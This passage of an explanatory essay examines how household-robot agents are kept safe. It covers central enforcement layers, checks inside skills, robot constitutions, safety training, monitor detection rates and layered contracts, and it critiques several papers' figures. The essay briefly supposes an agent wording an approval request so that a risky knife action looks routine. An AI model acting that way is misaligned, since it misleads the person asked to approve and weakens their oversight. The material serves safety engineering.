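The owner could divide the capacity, with 15 kilograms for one robot and 10 for the other. The two limits now add up to 25, so the shelf is safe even if the robots never communicate. But the second robot must refuse a 12-kilogram crate even when the shelf is empty.

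Alternatively, both layers can use a shared record of the load, but they have to check the total and reserve the space in one step. Otherwise both could read "0 kilograms" at the same moment and each approve its own crate. If a robot breaks down after reserving space, the record shows more weight than the shelf carries, which is the safer error. If the network fails, the layers have to refuse new loads or return to fixed shares agreed in advance.

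*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a framework for software agents whose decisions can depend on events in several agents. To its authors' knowledge, it is the first to provide this kind of check at runtime. People put things on a shelf too, so the layers would need a scale under it or a margin for what the household might add.

### Harm through people

The robot can also cause harm without moving. Suppose the owner asks whether the pan has cooled, the agent says yes, and she burns her hand. Or suppose she asks whether she can take two medicines together and gets a wrong answer. In both cases the motors receive no command, so a layer between the agent and the motors has nothing to check.

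An engineer can also route the loudspeaker and the screen through the layer. The layer can then enforce simple rules, such as answering questions about medicines only with text a pharmacist has approved. It can check the statement "the pan is cool" against a temperature sensor. It can also insert a warning when the owner reaches for a hot pan, but she may ignore it, because the layer can observe her movement but not block it.

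Most advice can't be checked against approved phrases or sensor readings. Whether a sentence is dangerous depends on whether it is true, who hears it and what that person does next, so the enforcement layer would need a fallible judge, probably another language model. Ray shows that for a given judge and given information, each rate of missed dangers sets a minimum rate of needless refusals. Adding more checks on the same information can't lower that minimum. This result assumes that a refusal doesn't change what comes next. If the agent rephrases its advice after every refusal, the assumption fails, and a test on unfiltered conversations may not predict how well the judge will do.

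Enforcement also depends on people when an action needs their approval. If the agent writes the request, it can present a risky action as routine: "I need the knife for a moment to finish dinner. OK?" The enforcement layer should instead write the request from the command it receives, and include the tool, the place and the people nearby. The owner may still approve the request without reading it, especially after many requests that day.

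### Which rules a filter can enforce

The table assumes that every command passes through the layer and that the layer's information is correct.

| Property | Can a filter on actions enforce it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The driving speed command never exceeds a fixed limit | Yes | Nothing further |
| No burner is on with a towel on it | Yes, with memory, for the robot's own actions | Somebody who thought of the hazard |
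| The robot hands over at most four tablets in 24 hours | Yes, with a counter | A trusted clock, and a record of tablets from other sources |
| The robot eventually delivers the medicine | No | A capable agent and working skills |
| The robot delivers the medicine by eight | No | An early alarm, and a person who can step in |
| The robot closes the cabinet after every opening | No, if it can only block or replace actions | A reliable skill for closing the door, which the layer can start |
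| The robot drives slowly when a person is within a metre | Only through a stricter rule | Earlier slowing, and a limit on how fast people move |
| Nobody is ever within ten centimetres of the arm | No | A barrier, or a rule about the arm's own motion |
| The robot's movements don't reveal an illness | Not by checking single runs without false alarms | A fixed route, or a comparison of plans |
| Two robots never overload a shelf | Not with separate 15-kilogram limits | Divided capacity or a shared record |
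| Nobody comes to harm by following the agent's advice | No | An agent that gives accurate advice, and approved text for the riskiest topics |

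## Checks inside the agent and its skills, compared with central checks

The agent and its skills have to provide accurate advice and a reliable way to close a cabinet door, because no filter on actions can provide them. Internal checks, whether in the agent's prompt, in training or in a skill's code, also use information that the kitchen robot's enforcement layer normally lacks.

### Written principles in the prompt

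Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround" introduced three laws for robots. A robot must not harm people, must obey orders unless this would harm someone, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two laws. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) discusses the story and examines which written principles, or *constitution*, would guide a robot well in many situations.

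Google DeepMind had already used a constitution in AutoRT, which Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues presented in 2024. The system collected training data with a fleet of robots. A robot drove up to a scene, and a vision-language model described the objects in it. A language model with the constitution in its prompt then proposed tasks. The constitution contained general principles adapted from Asimov, bans on tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects, and reminders of what the robot's body could do. A language model then reviewed each proposal and either rejected it or decided whether the robot needed human help.

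AutoRT's first step is an internal check because it influences what the agent proposes. Its review step is closer to a central check because every proposal goes through it. Neither step controls the robot's motion, so AutoRT also stopped a robot when the force on its joints exceeded a threshold, and a supervisor with a stop switch kept the robots in sight.

A constitution can help with requests that look harmless to a permission check. If somebody asks the kitchen robot to clean the sink with bleach and an acidic descaler, the robot is allowed to handle both bottles and to pour, but the mixture gives off chlorine gas. A language model can recognise the danger from the product names, even if nobody has written a rule about bleach. It also has access to the conversation, which may reveal whether somebody wants the knife to slice bread or to frighten a guest, while a layer that receives only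 "grasp the knife" can't distinguish the two.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark that measures this kind of judgement with questions about whether situations and actions are safe. The paper also tested automatic amendments to constitutions. An amendment might let a robot pass scissors handle first despite a ban on holding sharp objects near people. For one generated constitution, amendments raised the alignment rate, the share of answers that match human judgement, from 68.7% to 80.6%. Correct answers don't guarantee correct behaviour. In the ROSClaw tests, models that had access to the speed limits still proposed forbidden speeds.

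*Gemini Robotics* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes training Gemini Robotics-ER on ASIMOV examples. The model scored about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, on safety questions about images and real injuries. The comparison is therefore little evidence that the extra training improved its safety judgement.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) presents a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, with better coverage of rare injuries, video questions and tasks that involve physical constraints. In its approach, the model reasons about safety before acting, and separate low-level systems handle hazards such as collisions. In AutoRT, Google DeepMind also combined judgement inside the model with physical protection below it.

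### Safety as part of training

A learned controller that turns images into motion may not be able to follow a written constitution. Engineers can instead penalise unsafe behaviour during training. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with SPOC, a model that had learned household tasks by imitating expert demonstrations.

The model practised finding, picking up and fetching objects in simulated houses. After each step, a program assigned costs for damage. The cost was 1 if an object had moved or turned by more than a set amount, and 2 if this had happened to two or more objects. Hitting something that could damage the robot cost another 1. Training then looked for behaviour that maximised

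average reward − λ × (average cost − limit).

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty that rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, so the model gradually learns to complete tasks within the limit.

Zhang and colleagues start from a stricter goal, that no run should incur any cost. Reinforcement learning can't solve that problem directly, so they limit the average cost per run instead. That limit still allows a rare disaster. If 999 runs have a cost of zero and one has a cost of 50, the average is 0.05, which would satisfy a limit of 0.1.

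In the published results, Zhang and colleagues reduced the cumulative cost by 83.58% compared with the best earlier method and raised task success by 3.85%. The first version of the paper set the training limit at a fifth of the earlier method's cost, so the reduction was slightly larger than the roughly 80% required. The costs in that version cover objects and the robot's hardware but not people, so a controller trained this way may learn to move carefully around objects but not around people.

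Hu and colleagues, who built the AEGIS filter, object that retraining takes a lot of computation and is hard to apply to existing models. They also note that penalties make safety a soft objective, which the model can trade off against reward, whereas a filter imposes a hard constraint.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that training a controller on physical robots would be slow and expensive, and that its mistakes could hurt somebody. *SafeDojo* (2026) therefore trains the controller inside a learned model that generates video of what would happen next, and estimates the risk of collision from that model's internal representation. The controller can make mistakes there without hurting anyone, but it learns only about dangers that the video model predicts correctly.

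Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, address the weakness of averages. They train a second network, a *safety critic*, to estimate the worst moment that lies ahead. If ℓ is the safety margin at each moment, positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation, the critic approximates

V(s) = max over behaviours of min over time of γᵗℓ,

where γ, slightly below 1, gives later moments less weight. Suppose the margins during a run are 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.5. Their average is positive, but the minimum is −0.2, which exposes the violation.

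The margin comes from a vision-language model that answers weighted questions about each image, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. A simple statistical model then adjusts the resulting scores to match a label that records whether anything unsafe happened in the run. During training, when the critic rates the controller's action as safe, the controller learns only to do the task; otherwise, it learns only to get back to safety.

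The finished controller runs without a filter. The table compares it with SafeVLA and with VisionCBF, an earlier method that Tayal and Nambi describe as a runtime filter added to a fixed controller. The percentages are the share of runs that reached the goal without any violation, and the costs are averages per run.

| Simulated task | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car past obstacles | 22%, cost 2.66 | 18%, cost 1.31 | 32%, cost 1.30 |
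| Driving a TurtleBot through a cluttered room | 34%, cost 14.6 | 38%, cost 12.1 | 54%, cost 6.90 |
| Finding a location in a house | 59%, cost 1.82 | 24%, cost 1.22 | 68%, cost 1.44 |
| Fetching an object in a house | 34%, cost 8.98 | 18%, cost 6.34 | 49%, cost 5.50 |
| Reaching past an obstacle with an arm | 34%, cost 13.4 | 29%, cost 6.8 | 45%, cost 3.50 |

ShieldVLA completed more tasks safely than the filter in all five settings, probably because a trained controller can choose a clear path from the start, while a filter intervenes only when danger is close. But even in ShieldVLA's best result, about a third of runs failed or included a violation. The filter worked from images, so the comparison doesn't show how well a filter with reliable distance sensors would have done.

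The paper reports an average cost reduction of 57% compared with SafeVLA, but the reductions in its table average about 47%, or 55% if one adds up the costs first. It also says ShieldVLA is robust to changed colours and lighting because the critic becomes more cautious and switches to recovery earlier. The critic acts only during training, so it can't have done this in the tests. The data do show the robustness, though. With changed colours, SafeVLA's cost on the TurtleBot task rose from 14.6 to 22.6, while ShieldVLA's rose from 6.9 to 7.8.

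### Limits in a skill's own code

A supplier can also program a check directly into a skill, and grip force shows why this is useful. Two fingers hold a glass by friction. If each finger presses with force N, the glass has mass m and the coefficient of friction is μ, the glass stays up as long as

2μN ≥ mg, or N ≥ mg/(2μ).

For a filled glass of 400 grams with μ = 0.5, each finger must press with about 4 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, the force rises to about 10 newtons. A two-kilogram pot with μ = 0.5 needs about 20 newtons per finger. If the enforcement layer has only one fixed limit, that limit must be at least 20 newtons for the robot to lift the pot, but a thin wine glass might break well below that.

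The "grasp" skill can do better because it has information about the target object and the progress of the grasp. It can close the fingers gently until they touch something, increase the force until the glass stops slipping, and stop at a limit chosen for glass. It can also detect contact that comes too early. If the glass is 7 centimetres wide and the fingers meet resistance at 8.5, something about as thick as a human finger may be in the way, and the skill should open the gripper at once.

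The enforcement layer could run the same test if it had the force readings and the expected width. But the width would come from the skill, so a supplier's mistake would affect both checks. If the skill reported 8.5 centimetres for a 7-centimetre glass, the layer would treat contact with somebody's finger as contact with the glass.

Such checks can also react faster because they run in the controller's own loop, but the owner usually can't see whether they work for every object.

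### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers had a similar dispute about where checks belong. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark consider a file sent from one computer to another. The network can check every packet, but a disk can still misread the file or a program can miscopy it. Only a comparison at the destination covers the whole transfer. Checks inside the network can save time by catching errors early, but they can't replace that comparison.

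The paper supports this with a case from MIT. Programmers there relied on a network that checked data on each link between machines. One of the computers connecting the links occasionally swapped bytes while copying data internally, where no check applied. Over time, this corrupted many of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

The argument applies well to a robot's task. A layer can confirm that each motor command was permitted, but the agent, the skill and the person at the table are best placed to check whether the right glass reached the right person. The argument also applies to the grip-force example, because the skill at the end of the chain has the most information about the contact.

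The end-to-end argument applies less well to protecting people. A robot can't undo a crushed finger the way a computer can request a damaged file again. Both parties to a file transfer also have an interest in getting the file right, but a skill's supplier may be careless, and someone else suffers the injury. Saltzer, Reed and Clark allow for this kind of problem with encryption. They think applications should encrypt their own data, but that the network may also encrypt everything in case a misbehaving program sends out secrets. A central safety check is justified in the same way, since it protects people from endpoints they have no reason to trust.

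Central checks also make rules uniform. Suppose the kitchen robot has ten skill modules from ten suppliers, and each supplier has a 95% chance of implementing the owner's speed rule correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a central rule, only one team has to get it right, but a mistake by that team affects every skill. Lowering the limit later means changing one setting instead of ten programs. An inspector can examine one piece of code and one log, and the result stays valid when a supplier releases an update, as long as the check doesn't rely on anything the supplier provides.

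### A simulated comparison

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin and colleagues compared a central layer with checks inside skills. They simulated an arm on a mobile base, with six skills and four rule profiles, and ran six methods through five series of 200 trials, each with its own random seed. In half the trials, the agent attempted an action the rules did not allow. In the others, the researchers injected a problem during execution: excessive force or speed, too many retries, a missing result, entry into a forbidden zone or a person coming too close. Separate trials tested recovery from failures such as a missed grasp or a blocked path.

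| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Violations detected during execution | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| Filter modelled on AutoRT | 96.2% | 0% | 32.0% |
| Filter modelled on RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Full enforcement layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 90.7% |

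No method refused a legitimate action. The full layer also recovered faster than the skills did, in 0.17 seconds on average against 0.60.

The central layer did best on every measure, but its lead in intercepting unauthorised actions seems to come from its rules rather than its location. The checks inside skills intercepted exactly as many of these actions as the fixed rules, which, as the paper describes them, also form a central check. Moving the same rules from one place to the other therefore made no difference. Both methods lacked rules that depend on context, such as forbidden zones and missing approval. A skill with those rules and the necessary information could presumably have intercepted 96.2% too.

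The two filters modelled on other systems used the same rule check as the full layer, so all three inevitably got the same score. The AutoRT-style filter applied programmed rules to labelled requests instead of asking a language model to interpret a constitution, so its 96.2% score isn't evidence of how effective written principles are.

A more serious problem with the detection rates is that the simulated monitor found violations by chance. Each rule profile had a preset probability of noticing a violation, called its *sensitivity*, of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The average was 0.6, close to the 61.3% of violations that the layer detected. The figure for the skills probably also reflects a setting. On a related measure, how faithfully a method enforces the rules after detecting a violation, the skills scored exactly 60% in all five series, which looks more like a programmed constant than an outcome.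 If the researchers had given the skills the higher sensitivity, the ranking could have been reversed.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this may look circular and respond with a test that varied the sensitivity from 0 to 1. Detection rose with sensitivity, as expected. This shows that the simulation responds to the setting, but it doesn't explain why a central monitor should have a higher sensitivity than a skill.

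In the same test, the monitor detected a smaller share of violations than its sensitivity at every setting above zero that they report. At a sensitivity of 0.6, for example, it detected only 46.9%. This contradicts their claim that it should detect at least as large a share as its sensitivity because it gets several chances to detect each violation. They assume that the monitor checks for every type of violation, but it checked for people only when the sensitivity was above 0.7, and people caused one sixth of the violations. The detection rate was about four fifths of the sensitivity at settings up to 0.6, and nearly equal to it at 0.8 and 1.0.

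This also affects the figures for *unsafe continuation*, the share of violations after which the robot carried on. The paper gives 64.9% for the skills and 22.2% for the layer. For the skills, detected and continued violations add up to 100%, but for the layer they add up to only 83.5%. In the test with varying sensitivity, the violations missing from the total fell from 20.4% to 3.6% when the monitor was set to look for people, a drop of almost exactly one sixth of all violations. Most likely, the layer's count leaves out intrusions by people when the monitor wasn't set to look for them. If it included every undetected violation, the layer's figure would be 38.7%. That is still better than the skills' figure, but the gap shrinks from 43 percentage points to 26.

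For a household robot, the detection rate for people matters most. The layer's rate was 24.8%, and a driving skill that always used its own laser scanner, whatever profile the owner had selected, might do better.

The recovery figures also seem to depend on how the researchers set up the simulation. The fixed rules recovered in 46.0% of cases and the AutoRT-style filter in 32.0%, although neither has a recovery mechanism. Results varied by only 3 or 4 percentage points between series, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and the description of the methods doesn't explain it either. Removing the layer's recovery component lowered its success from 93.0% to 31.1%. This shows that the component matters within the simulation, but not that recovery works better centrally than inside a skill.

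The paper reports very strong statistical significance for the layer's advantage over the other methods. Because the probabilities were preset, this shows only that the random draws reliably reproduce the settings. Running more trials would increase the significance without adding information.

According to Qin and colleagues, the simulation code is public, so other researchers could give both methods the same rules and sensitivities and measure how much of the difference remains. A more useful experiment would have several teams write skills independently, with and without a shared layer, and count the checks that they forget or implement differently. The main arguments for central checks are uniformity, easier audits and independence from suppliers, and a simulation in which one team wrote everything can't test any of these.

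### Using both

An engineer can keep the checks inside the skills and add a central layer. How much this helps depends on how often both fail at the same time. Suppose the grasping skill and the central layer each miss a hand near the gripper 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it in 0.25% of cases. But if both use the same camera, and steam on its lens causes four fifths of each one's misses, both miss the hand in at least 4% of cases. The second check then catches at most a fifth of the hands that the first one misses.

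Combining different kinds of information helps more. A force sensor in the gripper can detect a finger that the camera missed, though only after contact.

Internal safety still matters when the central check is good. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous command in a thousand. One will get through about every 500 days if the controller proposes two a day, but about every five days if it proposes 200.

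A filter that is active during training can even make the controller more dangerous. The controller might learn to move the arm towards the counter at full speed, because the glass arrives sooner and the filter always slows the arm in time. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues discuss this problem in their paper on shielding. When the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the designer has to decide how to score the original proposal. If the controller receives the reward earned by the safe replacement, nothing trains it to stop proposing the unsafe action, so the robot will always need the shield. If it receives a penalty instead, it can learn to avoid the action.

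Dependence on the filter becomes dangerous when an engineer switches the filter off, loosens it or moves the controller to a robot with a different filter. A supplier can test for this dependence by running the finished controller in simulation without the filter. The owner can also monitor how often the enforcement layer corrects each version of a skill. ShieldVLA avoids the dependence because its critic changes what the controller learns but never corrects an action. However, this leaves the finished controller with no protection of its own against its mistakes.

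In a May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose a more formal way to divide the work. They argue that a safe action must meet three requirements, and that the information needed to check each one becomes available at a different time. The plan must fit the user's intentions and the applicable rules, which can be checked before the robot senses its surroundings. Checking that the surroundings are suitable requires sensor data, and checking that the motion is safe requires information about what happens while the robot moves.

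In their example, a care robot has to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if they need it. The first layer rejects a plan that omits the water or disturbs somebody's rest. The second finds that a clinical procedure is under way in room 15, removes that visit, and lowers the speed limit for a dimly lit corridor. The third supervises the robot's movements as it drives.

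Each layer has a *contract*, which states what the layer assumes and what it guarantees with a certain probability if the assumption is true. The guarantee of one layer provides the assumption of the next. If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then the probability that all three do is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

however their failures are related. With 99% for each layer, the result is at least 97%. With 90% it is at least 70%, and with 60% the formula gives a negative number, which says nothing. So the method is useful only if each layer is already very reliable. Bensalem and colleagues list the estimation of these probabilities as an open problem, because successive events on a running robot aren't independent samples and conditions change after deployment.

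The paper makes a good case for checking at several times, but a weaker one for exactly three layers. Its central proposition is that a design with fewer layers must either miss a requirement or recreate the three stages inside one component. A single program that checks the plan, then the room and then the motion would count as the second case, so it could hardly be a counterexample. The paper considers only checks outside the model and leaves out safety training. It does show that a central system can judge intent if it receives the user's instruction as well as the agent's request, but the system then needs a way to interpret language, and errors in that interpretation can make its judgments wrong.

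Contracts could also connect skills to the enforcement layer. The grasping skill might guarantee a grip of at most 10 newtons on glassware, assuming the layer keeps the arm below a certain speed. The layer can enforce that speed limit and use a separate force sensor to check the guarantee. If the skill breaks its guarantee, the layer can stop the grasp and withdraw the skill's permission to handle glass.

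The table applies this division of work to the kitchen robot. The main check belongs where the information it needs is available and reliable, and the second check should not be vulnerable to the same failures.

| Hazard | Main check | Why there | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot moves too fast near people | Central filter on motion commands | One limit has to cover every skill | The skill's own slowing |
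| A module uses the knife without permission | Central permission check | The request names the tool | Written principles in the agent's prompt |
| A person steps in during a task | Central execution monitor, active in every profile | It has to watch the whole robot, whichever skill is running | The driving skill's own scanner |
| The gripper crushes a glass or a finger | Force check inside the skill | The skill knows the object and the stage of the grasp | A fixed central force limit with a separate sensor |
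| Somebody asks for a dangerous mixture of cleaning products | The agent's judgement, guided by a constitution | The danger lies in the meaning of the request | A central ban on known combinations |
| The arm knocks over objects on its way | Safety training | The controller can choose a clear path early | A central collision filter |
| Two skills interfere with each other | Central rule that covers both | Neither skill knows what the other is doing | The agent's plan |
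| An update removes a skill's safety check | Central testing before activation | The owner can't rely on the supplier to notice | Central limits on force and speed |
| The main computer fails | Hardware stop or separate fallback controller | No check on that computer can be relied on | A person with an emergency stop |
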